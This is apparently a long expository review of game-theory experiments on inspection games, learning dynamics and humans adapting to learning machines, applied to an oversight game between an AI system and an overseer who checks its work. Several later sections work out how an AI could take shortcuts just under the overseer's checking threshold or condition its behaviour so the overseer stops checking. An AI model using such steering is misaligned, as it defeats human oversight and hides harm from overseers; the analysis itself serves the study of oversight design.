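Inspectors did inspect less under the heavy penalty, as predicted, but the change was far too small. Citizens stole less, which the equilibrium rules out. The inspectors' error gave them a reason to do so. Under the light penalty, the inspection rate was 52%, low enough that a theft gained 5 − 0.52 × 6, or about 1.9 points, on average. Under the heavy penalty, the rate was 35%, still high enough that a theft yielded 5 − 0.35 × 25, or about −3.8 points. Citizens responded only partly to these incentives, since many still stole when theft lost them points on average.

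Quantal response equilibrium accounts for most of this. With λ = 0.2, it predicts inspection rates of 54% under the light penalty and 39% under the heavy one, and theft rates of 59% and 28%. Only the theft rate under the heavy penalty is clearly off, because people stole more than 28% of the time. Rauhut and Junker fitted a different model, in which simulated players' decisions depend on both expected payoffs and random noise. It matched well when noise made up about half of each decision. They conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational.

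The table only partly supports the idea that 15 rounds was too short for people to reach equilibrium. Inspection rates were closer to the prediction in the second half than in the first, but theft rates were further from it. The two halves compare different groups of people, and those in the second half had just experienced the other penalty, so a contrast effect could also explain the difference.

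Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested the penalty prediction with a similar theft game. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, describes the prediction as corroborated by that work, but the data from Leipzig corroborate only the half about inspectors. The 2015 experiment, with 200 people, tested the corresponding prediction about rewards, which is that increasing the reward for catching thieves should reduce theft and leave the inspection rate unchanged. Theft fell as predicted, but inspections also rose. In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives as well as the other side's.

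People's own incentives affect their choices even more before they have had a chance to learn. In 2001, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had people play matching pennies once. When the payoffs were symmetric, 48% of the first players chose the top row. When Goeree and Holt raised one of the first player's payoffs in that row from 80 to 320, 96% chose it. The equilibrium rate was 50% in both cases.

Fines and bonuses have different equilibrium effects if the money passes between the AI and the overseer. Suppose the AI's penalty of 3 went to the overseer. Checking would then be worth −1 + 3s, and the equilibrium shortcut rate would fall from 20% to 12.5%. If the overseer instead had to pay a bonus of 1 whenever a check found compliance, the shortcut rate would rise to a third, as it does with Agarwal and colleagues' extra loss for needless audits. In *Encouraging compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman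 and colleagues (2014) compared the two in an inspection game. Fines did deter non-compliance, while bonuses did much less harm than the theory predicts.

*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) extends the inspection game. In the experiment, 675 people played a single round in groups of three. One person in each group could take money meant for the German Red Cross, knowing the penalty but not the chance of detection. Another chose that chance, from 25% to 85%, and higher chances cost more. When a participant had set the penalty deliberately, the people in charge of detection chose higher chances at higher penalties, the opposite of what happens in the inspection game. They did not do this when a computer had drawn the penalty at random. They earned nothing for catching anyone, so their choices reflect a sense of duty or a wish to punish more than an inspector's incentives.

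The penalty result holds only if potential takers expect fewer checks when penalties rise. In the experiment, about a third of them expected less detection at higher penalties, another third expected more, and the rest expected no change or showed no pattern. On average, their expectations hardly changed. They took the money less often when the penalty was higher, as people would if they treated detection as a fixed risk.

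Baris, Gupta and Araral (2025), in *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance*, gave inspectors and firms three options each, including a cheap audit that detects little. In nine sessions with 164 people in India, Singapore and Kazakhstan, inspectors chose the cheap audit in more than 60% of rounds, yet firms complied far more than the theory predicts. The best predictor of a firm's compliance was whether it was already complying. A thorough inspection raised compliance for about three rounds, and a single fine had no significant immediate effect.

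Only the evidence about inspectors carries over directly to oversight games, because the inspected side there is an AI system. A heavier penalty deters an AI system that learns, at least for a while, if its overseer is slow to reduce checks. The inspectors in Leipzig reduced theirs much less than the equilibrium requires.

Real overseers might not respond even this well. Rauhut and Junker told inspectors after each round whether the citizen had stolen, even when they had not inspected, whereas an engineer who accepts a code change without reviewing it gets no such report.

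### Cycles among people

Noise could also explain why people don't cycle as widely as the simplest learning rules do. In Rauhut and Junker's simulations, players without noise produced large swings in crime and inspection around the Nash rates. A little noise removed most of the swings, much as an entropy bonus damps the loop in the inspection game.

Human play cycles, but the cycles are hard to see. Most of the evidence comes from rock-paper-scissors and its variants. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) gave people unusually good conditions for learning. In 11 sessions, groups of eight played three-minute periods in which each person earned money continuously against the average strategy of the group. A coloured map showed what every possible mixture of actions would currently earn, and people could click on a new mixture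 at any time.

All versions of the game had the same equilibrium, with the three actions at 25%, 25% and 50%. A standard model in which people gradually move towards best responses predicts that cycles die out in one version and last in the others. In continuous time, people cycled in the predicted direction in all versions. The cycles were smaller in the version where the model predicted they would die out, and there they usually shrank from one period to the next. But even in later periods, the distance between the mixture people played and the equilibrium mixture was still about 0.1.

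Average play in the stable version was close to equilibrium. It was 23.6%, 26.5% and 50% when people's mixtures moved slowly towards the point they had clicked. In the unstable versions, average play was further from equilibrium, mostly in the direction that the theory of lasting cycles predicts. So even over a long record, average human play can differ from the equilibrium, as it does under fictitious play in Shapley's game.

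The cycles seemed to vanish when people played the stable version in discrete rounds, with 20 rounds per period. But *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) reports significant cycles in the discrete treatments too, using a corrected way of counting.

An experiment with much longer records supports the comment. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had 360 students play 300 rounds in groups of six, with a random opponent each round. On average, people chose rock 36%, paper 33% and scissors 32% of the time, close to the equilibrium of one third each. But the groups drifted from playing slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again. A full cycle took between 32 and 56 rounds on average, depending on the payoffs, so a period of 20 rounds would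 not have contained one. The cycling was, if anything, slightly faster in the second half of the experiment.

The group could cycle without any individual intending it. Wang and colleagues found that winners tended to repeat their action and that, in most versions of the game, losers tended to switch to whatever would have beaten the opponent's last choice. A model built only from players' responses to winning, losing and tying reproduced the speed of the cycles. If players had responded only to their own last action, not its result, there would have been almost no cycling. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game*, a 2019 review, adds that the group can cycle even if individuals are equally likely to switch in either direction, as long as how often they repeat an action depends on the result. It also notes that nobody has yet explained how people come to respond this way.

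In 2014, Bin Xu, Shuang Wang and Zhijian Wang reported that play also cycled persistently in twelve games with the inspection game's structure, in which each side has two actions. Replicator dynamics predicted well which games would cycle faster.

### Modelling the path

In 1999, Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho proposed an influential model of how people learn in games, called experience-weighted attraction. Each action has an attraction, a running score that fades with time. After each round, the player adds the payoff they received to the score of the action they took. They also add to every other action's score the payoff it would have earned, multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1. The logit formula then turns the scores into probabilities of choosing each action. With δ = 0, people learn only from the payoffs they received, as in Erev and Roth's reinforcement model. With δ = 1, they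 give full weight to the payoffs they would have received from other actions, and the model behaves like fictitious play with a fading memory. Estimates of δ for people usually fall between these two values.

An overseer who checks and finds compliance gets a payoff of −1, but would have got 0 by trusting. If δ is 0, the overseer learns only that checking had a bad result. If δ is 1, the overseer also learns that trusting would have been better, and moves towards it faster. After an undetected shortcut, both kinds of learner will go on trusting until the harm appears, because until then trusting seems to have earned 0 rather than a loss of 5. Players in laboratory games nearly always see their payoffs at once, so the experiments probably overstate how quickly an overseer would return to checking.

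### Do experienced players do better?

Students playing for small sums may not play as professionals do. In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders found that top tennis players at Wimbledon and similar tournaments won about equally often when serving to the left and to the right, as equilibrium requires. The players still switched direction more often than random play would, though this bias was weaker than in laboratory subjects. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta reported in 2003 that professional footballers taking penalties came even closer to equilibrium, with about equal scoring rates in each direction and choices that showed no dependence on earlier kicks.

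Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that Spanish professional footballers played O'Neill's card game and a stylised penalty game very close to equilibrium in the laboratory, but students did not. If skill at being unpredictable carried over from one task to another, experienced reviewers might also play close to equilibrium in oversight games.

Two papers in 2010 cast serious doubt on the claim that professionals play equilibrium strategies in the laboratory. Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley tested professional poker players, bridge players and American soccer players, and found that none of them came close to equilibrium play. Wooders reanalysed the Spanish data and found that the professionals' averages were closer to equilibrium than random play would usually produce. Those who had overused an action in the first half of the experiment tended to underuse it in the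 second, as if correcting the total, which truly random players wouldn't do. On these measures the students were closer to equilibrium than the professionals. The evidence from sport still stands, but it concerns people with years of practice at one game, immediate feedback and opponents who punish any pattern.

### Where people do settle

Experience moves people toward equilibrium more effectively in games that don't require randomness. In Vernon Smith's market experiments, published in 1962, buyers and sellers who knew only their own values brought prices close to the competitive equilibrium within a few trading periods. In a guessing game that Rosemarie Nagel studied in 1995, the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average guess, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. Guesses averaged about 37 in the first round and fell steadily over four rounds, but did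 not reach 0. In experiments on contributions to a shared fund, where keeping the money is the dominant action, people typically give about half of their money at first and much less after ten rounds, though some continue to give.

A large dataset suggests that the difficulty of a game affects how far people start from equilibrium. Jian-Qiao Zhu, Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated games, played without any chance to learn. A neural network trained on these choices predicted new ones better than the leading behavioural theories did. A simplified version of the network showed that this was because people respond less well to their incentives, and reason less about the other player, when a game is more complex. This implies that no single λ will describe a person in every game, which may partly explain why the fitted values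 vary so much.

Longer play has not brought people to mixed equilibria. Selten and Chmura's subjects played 200 rounds, and Nash equilibrium was still the worst description of their behaviour among the theories compared. People in such games seem to choose each action at a rate that cycles slowly within a band, is pulled towards even odds, and responds to their own payoffs. An engineer in the inspection game would probably check more than 25% of the time if shortcuts were discovered immediately, as they are in the laboratory. If shortcuts stayed hidden, the same way of learning would lead the engineer to check less.

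## What happens when people play against machines that learn?

Experimenters can choose how a machine opponent learns, which they cannot do with a human one, so they can test whether the machine's learning rule determines where play ends up. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports the most direct test. Each participant moved a mouse from side to side to keep a bar on a web page as small as possible. The bar showed the participant's current cost, which depended on the mouse's position and on a number the participant could not see. A program adjusted that number to reduce its own cost.

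Let h be the person's position, from −1 at the left edge of the window to +1 at the right, and let m be the machine's number. The costs were

person: h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine: m²/2 + h² − hm.

The person's cost is lowest, at zero, when h = 0.1 and m = 0.7. The machine's cost is lowest when h and m are both 0. The two sides' objectives therefore differ but are not directly opposed, and each side controls only one of the numbers.

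### Four equilibria of one game

If m stays fixed, the bar is smallest at h = m/3 − 2/15. If h stays fixed, the machine's cost is lowest at m = h. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium.

In the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, the person chooses h taking into account that the machine will respond with m = h. Substituting h for m makes the person's cost 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2.

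In a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, each side correctly conjectures how far the other will move in response to a small move of its own, and chooses its best action given that conjecture. In this game, the machine moves 1.35 units for every unit the person moves, and the person moves 0.54 units in the opposite direction for every unit the machine moves.

In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule for responding instead of a single action. Suppose the machine's rule is m = Lh. The person's best reply is then

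h = (22L − 10)/(35L² − 50L + 75),

which is zero when L = 5/11. By always moving five elevenths as far as the person, the machine makes h = 0 the person's best choice and so reaches its own optimum. If it could commit only to a fixed value of m, it could not get its cost below 0.016.

| Equilibrium | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
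| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine-led reverse Stackelberg | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### A machine that follows

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with a different learning rule and a new group of 20 people, who earned a fixed $2. In the first, the machine used gradient descent. It updated 60 times a second, each time closing a set fraction of the gap between m and h. The researchers tried seven fractions from 0 to 1 in 40-second trials. The machine takes about four seconds to close half the gap at a fraction of 0.003, and it copies the person immediately at a fraction of 1.

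When the machine kept its action fixed, people settled near the Nash equilibrium. As the machine responded faster, they moved towards the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, and their costs fell. The reported test statistics imply an average position of about −0.18 with the stationary machine and 0.19 with the machine that copied them.

People could find these points by moving the mouse and watching the bar. If the machine hardly reacts during a small test movement, the bar shows the effect of changing h alone, and the person reaches the best response to the current m. If the machine copies the movement, the bar shows the effect of changing both numbers, and the person reaches the Stackelberg equilibrium. Chasnov and colleagues note that a person who followed the slope of the cost at fixed m would have reached the Nash equilibrium whatever the machine's speed.

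The two extreme speeds are a poor test of mutual learning, because only the person had anything to learn. The stationary machine was already at its Nash action, and the copying machine always played its best response. The intermediate speeds are a better test, because both sides adapted gradually.

### A machine that models the person

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people reacted to it. It played a rule m = Lh for 20 seconds, then the same rule with a small constant added, and compared the person's positions in the two trials. It then switched to the best rule against that reaction.

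The machine started with L = 1. In theory, a person facing this rule moves a fifth as far as the machine, in the opposite direction, and the machine's best rule against that reaction has L = 1.17. But people react differently to the new rule, so the machine has to estimate their reaction again. The predicted values of L are 1, 1.17, 1.26, 1.30 and so on, approaching 1.35, and the gap to 1.35 roughly halves each time.

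After ten rounds, neither the machine's rule nor people's reactions differed significantly from the consistent-conjectures equilibrium, but the actions did. They had moved away from the Stackelberg equilibrium, though the machine's average action had moved only about three quarters of the predicted distance.

The machine accurately estimated people's reactions, but using those estimates made it do worse, while people did better. In each round, it chose the rule that worked best against people's current reaction, without accounting for how the new rule would change that reaction.

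### A machine that steers

The third machine adjusted its rule using only its own cost. It tried two slightly different values of L in separate trials, then shifted L in the direction that had produced the lower cost. Over ten such pairs of trials, people moved from the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium towards the machine's optimum, and their own costs rose. The machine could steer people without estimating what they wanted because they responded well to each rule they faced.

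The final actions may not have matched the machine's optimum. In the 2023 preprint, the difference between them narrowly missed significance, and the final rules differed significantly from the predicted ones. The test statistics and effect sizes are consistent with about ten observations rather than the stated 20, and with 20 the same difference in actions would probably have been significant. Still, the statistics imply average final actions of about 0.04 for the person and 0.03 for the machine, much closer to 0 than to the starting point of 0.2.

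Variants of the experiment gave similar results. The machine reached its optimum when it started from L = 0, and it could steer people to different targets when the researchers moved the optimum around a grid of nine points. All three experiments also followed the predicted pattern when the costs were not quadratic.

People in this game do better against a machine that steers them than against one that never moves from −0.2. In theory, a person's cost is 0.096 at the machine's optimum, compared with 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.080 at the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. This depends on the game's particular costs, and steering could be much worse for people in another game.

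People may not notice that a machine is steering them. In a survey covering all three experiments and their non-quadratic versions, the median participant rated their own performance −6 on a scale from −10 (perfect) to 10 (failure). The survey results combine the experiments, so participants the machine steered may have felt less successful than the rest.

Similar probing can also work in the person's favour. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, gave the person and the machine the same cost, h²/2 + m²/2, but only the person could see it. The machine began with a wrong guess about the best pair of actions, h and m. In one trial it held still, and the person's response revealed the best h. In the next it moved in step with the person, whose position revealed which way m should move. In theory, this roughly halves the remaining error in m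 each round. Over ten rounds, the machine's guesses converged on the optimum with 80 people in the simplest version and 20 in each of three versions with more dimensions. The experimenters had set the cost, so this doesn't show that the method would find what people want when nobody has told them what to minimise.

### When extra information misleads

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the gradient-descent experiment with five machine speeds, 25-second trials and 30 people per condition. In the main version, each side controlled two numbers. Outcomes again moved from near the Nash equilibrium to near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine became faster. At the middle speed, people ended up about halfway between the two.

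Another 30 people saw a small map of 49 dots around their cursor, each shaded to show what their cost would be at that position. This extra information moved outcomes back towards the Nash equilibrium, and at the middle speed people's costs even rose.

The map was correct only while the machine's action stayed the same. Following it meant following the slope of the cost at fixed m, which leads to the Nash equilibrium. When the machine was fast, the shading changed as soon as the person moved, and Isa and colleagues suggest that people then paid more attention to their actual cost.

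Part of the shift may have a simpler explanation. The program took 60 readings a second with the plain display but only 24 with the map, and the published algorithm updates the machine once per reading. If the program worked this way, the machine adapted two and a half times more slowly with the map, which alone would move outcomes towards the Nash equilibrium.

An overseer could have a misleading map of the same kind. Suppose an engineer in the inspection game checks 30% of tasks and the AI system almost never takes shortcuts. A dashboard based on the current rate of shortcuts would show that checking less saves money, which would be true until the AI adapted. An engineer who compared total costs over several rounds of training could learn to stay just above 25%, where the AI still does better by complying. The engineer would then lose about 0.25 per task, compared with 1 at the Nash equilibrium.

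### Exploiting a learning algorithm

People can also deliberately steer a machine's choices. In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), more than 600 people each played a market game for 40 rounds against one of five learning algorithms. They knew that they faced a computer but not how it learned. Each side chose a quantity to produce at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price was 109 minus the total quantity. At the Nash equilibrium, both produce 36 and earn 1,296. But if one side keeps producing 54, the other's most profitable response is to produce 27, and the first side then earns 1,458 while the second earns 729.

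Against computers that played a best response to the last round, or that learned by trial and error, people usually took the role of Stackelberg leader. They earned substantially more than four of the five algorithms. People could earn the highest profits against a computer that used reinforcement learning, but they needed a lot of luck to do so.

Some participants found methods even more profitable than leading. Such a method is easy to construct against a computer that plays a best response to the previous round. Repeating the quantities 108, 70, 54 and 42 earns an average of 1,520 per round if the computer makes no errors. Producing 108 drives the price to zero and loses 108, but the computer then produces nothing in the next round, and profits stay high while it gradually raises its output again. An overseer might do something similar by checking everything for a while and then trusting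 the AI until it starts taking shortcuts again.

The exception was a computer that copied whichever side had earned more in the last round. It did better on average than its human opponents. Whenever the price is above cost, the side that produces more earns more, so the computer copied opponents who produced more instead of cutting its own output. People who tried to lead by producing more drove both profits down, sometimes into losses. People were much less aggressive in a comparable experiment where they played each other.

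The evidence is less clear for games with only a mixed equilibrium, like the inspection game. Dürsch and colleagues report that Shachat and Swarthout found people playing much the same way against learning algorithms as against other people. The algorithms responded when people departed from equilibrium, but too weakly to gain much. Coricelli, however, found that people could exploit a biased form of fictitious play.

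In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi tested whether a player's role matters. Seventy-six people played 100 rounds against fictitious play and 100 against a more sophisticated "influence" algorithm, which accounts for how its own past choices affect its opponent. At equilibrium, players in both roles earn the same, but those in one role choose the action with the highest possible payoff two thirds of the time, while those in the other choose it only a third of the time.

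People in the first role scored more and played closer to equilibrium. People in the second role had to resist an attractive action, which is hard for anyone who learns mainly from rewards. The type of opponent mattered only in the first role, where people scored less against the influence algorithm than against fictitious play.

By this criterion, the AI has the harder role in the inspection game. Its highest payoff, +1, comes from taking a shortcut, but at equilibrium it does so on only 20% of tasks. The overseer's highest payoff, 0, comes from trusting, which the overseer does 75% of the time. An AI trained only on rewards might therefore take too many shortcuts, and an alert overseer could gain by checking more. However, Griessinger and colleagues report that the inspected side had the advantage in an inspection game with different payoffs, so the result may not hold under other payoffs.

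### Robots and neural interfaces

Some machines already adapt to their users while the users adapt to them. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that assists people's wrist movements while estimating the cost function each person is trying to minimise. Twenty people each completed five two-minute trials with its help. In a typical case, the robot's estimate settled within about 20 seconds at what the researchers call an apparent Nash equilibrium. The word "apparent" is needed because a steady estimate shows only that the robot has stopped adjusting, and people may not control their movements as the robot's model assumes. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) gives some independent support for the equilibrium, as it found that pairs of people who competed through physical movements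 mostly reached Nash solutions.

In a brain–machine interface, a program called a decoder translates neural activity into the movement of a cursor or a limb. The decoder adapts to the user while the user learns to control it. Simulations in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021) predict that a user and interface adapting together reach a stable equilibrium faster than a user adapting alone, and that a fairly broad range of learning rates works well for the interface. But *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a review, cites models in which the user and decoder become unstable together if their learning rates are badly matched.

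The review also reports that completely retraining the decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, while occasional adjustments do not. Reviewers' learning might be disrupted in the same way if each new version of an AI system failed in new places. It also isn't clear that both sides need to keep adapting. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) proves that, under its assumptions, mutual adaptation cannot beat the best fixed decoder combined with a user who learns to use it perfectly.

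In these applications, the person and the machine want the same thing, as in the off-switch game, but two adaptive partners can still fail to coordinate. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, tested AI agents in a cooperative cooking game with simulated partners that adapted to them. Agents trained by standard methods kept switching recipes and never settled on one with their partner. Agents trained against adaptive partners learned to commit to a recipe first, because their partners tended to wait and see. These agents succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the best standard method. Biswas and colleagues have not yet tested the agents with people.

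### From moving a mouse to checking an AI system

The bar experiments are the best evidence that a person and a learning machine can reach a predicted equilibrium, but they used a game where that is relatively easy. Its equilibria are in fixed actions, and two gradient learners would converge on the Nash equilibrium. The inspection game has only a mixed equilibrium, and the same kind of learning moves away from it. So the experiments do not show that people and machines would avoid the cycles that the theory predicts for oversight.

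Participants also got far better feedback than an overseer does. In a 40-second trial they received 2,400 updates of the exact cost, while an overseer may not learn until much later, if at all, that the AI took a shortcut they missed. Participants could also test the effect of a mouse movement in a moment, whereas an overseer who wanted to see how the AI responded to fewer checks might have to wait for the next round of training.

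The experimenters assigned the participants' goal, so it never changed. People's goals may be less stable in practice. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models a person who adapts only partially to a robot, and whose reward function changes as they learn what the robot can do. An engineer who came to think highly of an AI system might likewise stop looking for certain errors.

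The bar was always accurate, and the machine could affect it only through m. By contrast, an AI system that writes explanations of its own work can influence what the overseer believes about the cost. None of these experiments involved language or gave the machine a way to deceive anyone, so they may understate how much a machine could influence a person.

An AI can steer the overseer in the inspection game even without deception. Suppose the AI takes shortcuts on 19% of tasks if the overseer never checks, but on every task if the overseer checks at all. An overseer who never checks loses 5 × 0.19 = 0.95 per task. One who checks a share c of tasks loses c + 5(1 − c), which is at least 1, so the overseer does best by never checking. The AI then gets 0.19 per task, compared with 0 at the Nash equilibrium, and undetected shortcuts rise from 15% of tasks to 19%.

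The machine in the bar experiment found its steering rule by trying small variations, so an AI system might drift towards such a rule without planning to. But the rule works only if the overseer learns from total costs that checking makes things worse. An engineer who began checking would find a shortcut every time, while the harm from unchecked tasks might stay hidden for months. The engineer's natural reaction would be to check everything, which would leave the AI with −3 per task. The delay in discovering harm, which makes it hard for an overseer to learn the equilibrium, would therefore also make this engineer hard to steer.

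## Does it matter which side adapts faster?

In the experiments with the shrinking bar, people did better when the machine responded faster. An overseer and an AI system adapt at different speeds too, since a model in training can change thousands of times before its overseer revises a checking policy once. Speed affects how widely play swings and, in games with several equilibria, which equilibrium play reaches. The slower side can gain an advantage, but in the inspection game it must allow for how the faster side will respond.

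### When one side settles before the other moves

Suppose an AI system adjusts to its overseer within hours, while the overseer changes the checking rate once a quarter. The checking rate is effectively fixed while the AI adapts, so the AI settles on its best response well before the rate changes again. This difference in speed, called timescale separation, simplifies the analysis, which only has to track how the overseer changes the checking rate, given that the AI will play its best response to each rate.

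Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed this situation for learners with noisy feedback. Let x be the slow learner's strategy and y the fast learner's:

x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n) × [F(x, y) + noise]

y(n+1) = y(n) + b(n) × [G(x, y) + noise]

The step sizes a(n) and b(n) must each add up to infinity, so that learning doesn't stall before it reaches its target. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. The ratio a(n)/b(n) must also shrink to zero. Steps of a(n) = 1/n for the slow learner and b(n) = 1/n^0.6 for the fast one meet these conditions. The fast learner's steps are then about 6 times as large after 100 updates and 250 times as large after a million.

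The other main condition concerns the game. For every fixed x, the fast learner must settle on the same point r(x) wherever it starts, and r must be Lipschitz, which means that r(x) changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in x. Under the theorem's conditions, the gap between y and r(x) shrinks to zero, and in the long run x moves as if y were always equal to r(x).

Borkar's theorem assumes that the strategies stay within bounds, as probabilities do automatically. *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) proves that they do under stronger stability conditions. It also shows that with unbiased noise of limited size, the squared error shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of updates, so reducing the typical error tenfold takes about 100 times as many updates. A model in training can make that many, but an overseer who revises a policy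 four times a year can't.

Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, applied the theory to players who see only their own payoffs. Each player estimates what each action earns and moves gradually towards a smoothed best response. The estimates change faster than the strategies, and each player's strategy changes at its own speed. With two players, the slow one's strategy x then follows

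x′ = β₁(β₂(x)) − x,

where β₂(x) is the fast player's smoothed response to x, and β₁ gives the slow player's smoothed response to that. Leslie and Collins prove that play converges to a smoothed equilibrium in zero-sum games and in games with shared payoffs. It also converges in Shapley's game, where players who learn at the same speed can cycle forever. They did not find a proof for all two-player games.

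Their argument for matching pennies also works for the inspection game. If the slow overseer checks more, the AI takes fewer shortcuts, which gives the overseer less reason to check. So β₁(β₂(c)) falls as the checking rate c rises, and it equals c at exactly one rate. The overseer moves toward that rate from any other. If both sides respond with the precision λ = 2 used earlier, play settles at 44% checks and 18% shortcuts, whichever side is faster.

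### What speed changes by itself

Changing the players' learning rates does not move the resting points of ordinary gradient learning, because a player stops where its gradient is zero, whatever its learning rate. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) write in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* that learning rates affect whether a resting point is stable, but not whether it is a Nash equilibrium.

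In the inspection game without smoothing, no ratio of speeds makes play converge to the equilibrium. Under replicator dynamics, play still follows closed loops, and H remains constant once its two terms in t are multiplied by the AI's speed and its two terms in s by the overseer's. If both sides start at 50%, the rates vary as follows.

| Speeds | Range of checks | Range of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
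| Equal | 3% to 67% | 2% to 58% |
| AI ten times as fast | 7% to 52% | 0.02% to 88% |
| Overseer ten times as fast | almost 0% to 98% | 3% to 51% |

When one side adapts faster, its behavior swings more widely and the other side's swings less. Over a loop, the overseer still checks 25% of the time on average and the AI still takes 20% of shortcuts, and the average payoffs are still −1 and 0. Borkar's theorem doesn't apply here because the AI's response to a fixed checking rate jumps at 25%, from taking every shortcut below that rate to taking none above it.

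In other games, whether play settles at all can depend on the players' relative learning speeds. Chasnov and colleagues give an example of a zero-sum game between players A and B with a resting point that is not a Nash equilibrium, because A would gain by moving slightly in either direction if B stayed still. Play still settles there if B learns more than 0.4 times as fast as A, because B's reactions push A back. If B learns more slowly than that, play moves away.

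The point in this example is at least locally the best one for A once B's response is taken into account. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, show that this is no coincidence. In zero-sum games, a resting point that meets some technical conditions is stable at every sufficiently large ratio of speeds if and only if it is a local Stackelberg equilibrium with the slow player as leader. Earlier work had shown this only as the ratio went to infinity. A slow player in a zero-sum game can therefore get a leader's outcome without foresight.

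Speed also matters when a game has several stable equilibria. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) points out that players with different learning rates can reach different equilibria from the same start. The Oversight Game with a 1% chance of harm is an example. When both sides learn equally fast, they reach the equilibrium with oversight if their starting rates of asking and overseeing add up to more than 40%. If the AI learns 100 times as fast as the human, the condition becomes

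(asking rate) + 10 × (overseeing rate) > 220%.

Suppose an AI starts out asking for help 50% of the time and a human starts out overseeing 10% of the time. If both adapt at the same speed, they reach the equilibrium with oversight. If the AI adapts much faster, they don't, because it learns that asking is useless before the human learns to oversee. If the AI instead starts at 5% and the human at 25%, oversight disappears when they adapt at the same speed but survives when the AI is much faster, because the AI learns to ask before the human gives up. The slower side's starting habits matter more, so a company that wants a fast-learning AI to ask for help should make sure that its reviewers are attentive from the beginning.

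### A slow player who looks ahead

A slow player can do better by learning from the whole effect of its action, including the other side's response. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, study a leader who does this while a faster follower uses ordinary gradient learning. The leader's gradient has two parts:

direct effect + (effect of the follower's action on the leader) × (how the follower's action changes with the leader's).

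An ordinary gradient learner, however slowly it moves, uses only the direct effect of its action on its payoff. A leader that looks ahead also includes the indirect effect through the follower's response. In zero-sum games the two kinds of leader have the same resting points, because once the follower has minimised the leader's payoff, small changes in the follower's action hardly affect it, and the indirect part of the gradient is zero. In other games that part usually isn't zero, so looking ahead moves the resting points. Fiez and colleagues prove that their look-ahead method reaches local Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games under suitable conditions. In other games it can also settle elsewhere or cycle.

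Suppose the overseer in the inspection game adjusts slowly, reacting only to recent results, while the AI adapts at once. Each extra check directly changes the overseer's payoff by 5s − 1, where s is the shortcut rate. When the checking rate is below 25%, the AI takes every shortcut, so the direct effect is +4 and the overseer checks more. When the rate is above 25%, the AI takes no shortcuts, so the direct effect is −1 and the overseer checks less. The checking rate therefore hovers around 25%. Because it rises four times as fast as it falls, it spends a fifth of the time below 25%, and shortcuts average 20%. The overseer loses an average of 0.25 per task on checks and 0.75 on missed shortcuts, for a total of 1.

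An overseer who anticipates the AI's response, like the engineer who compared total costs over several rounds of training, sets the checking rate just above 25% and loses about 0.25 per task. If the rate were below 25%, the loss would be at least 4 once the AI had adapted. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. The AI's penalty now affects the overseer's payoff. Raising it from 3 to 7 lets the overseer check just over 12.5% of tasks and halves the loss.

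An AI can also lead if the overseer adapts faster. If the AI keeps its rate of shortcuts just under 20%, trusting gives the overseer a slightly better payoff than checking, so an overseer that adapts quickly always trusts.

| Slow side | Checks | Shortcuts | Overseer's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer, reacting to recent results | About 25% | 20% on average | −1 | 0 |
| Overseer, anticipating the AI | Just above 25% | 0% | About −0.25 | 0 |
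| AI, reacting to recent results | 25% on average | About 20% | −1 | 0 |
| AI, anticipating the overseer | 0% | Just under 20% | About −1 | About 0.2 |

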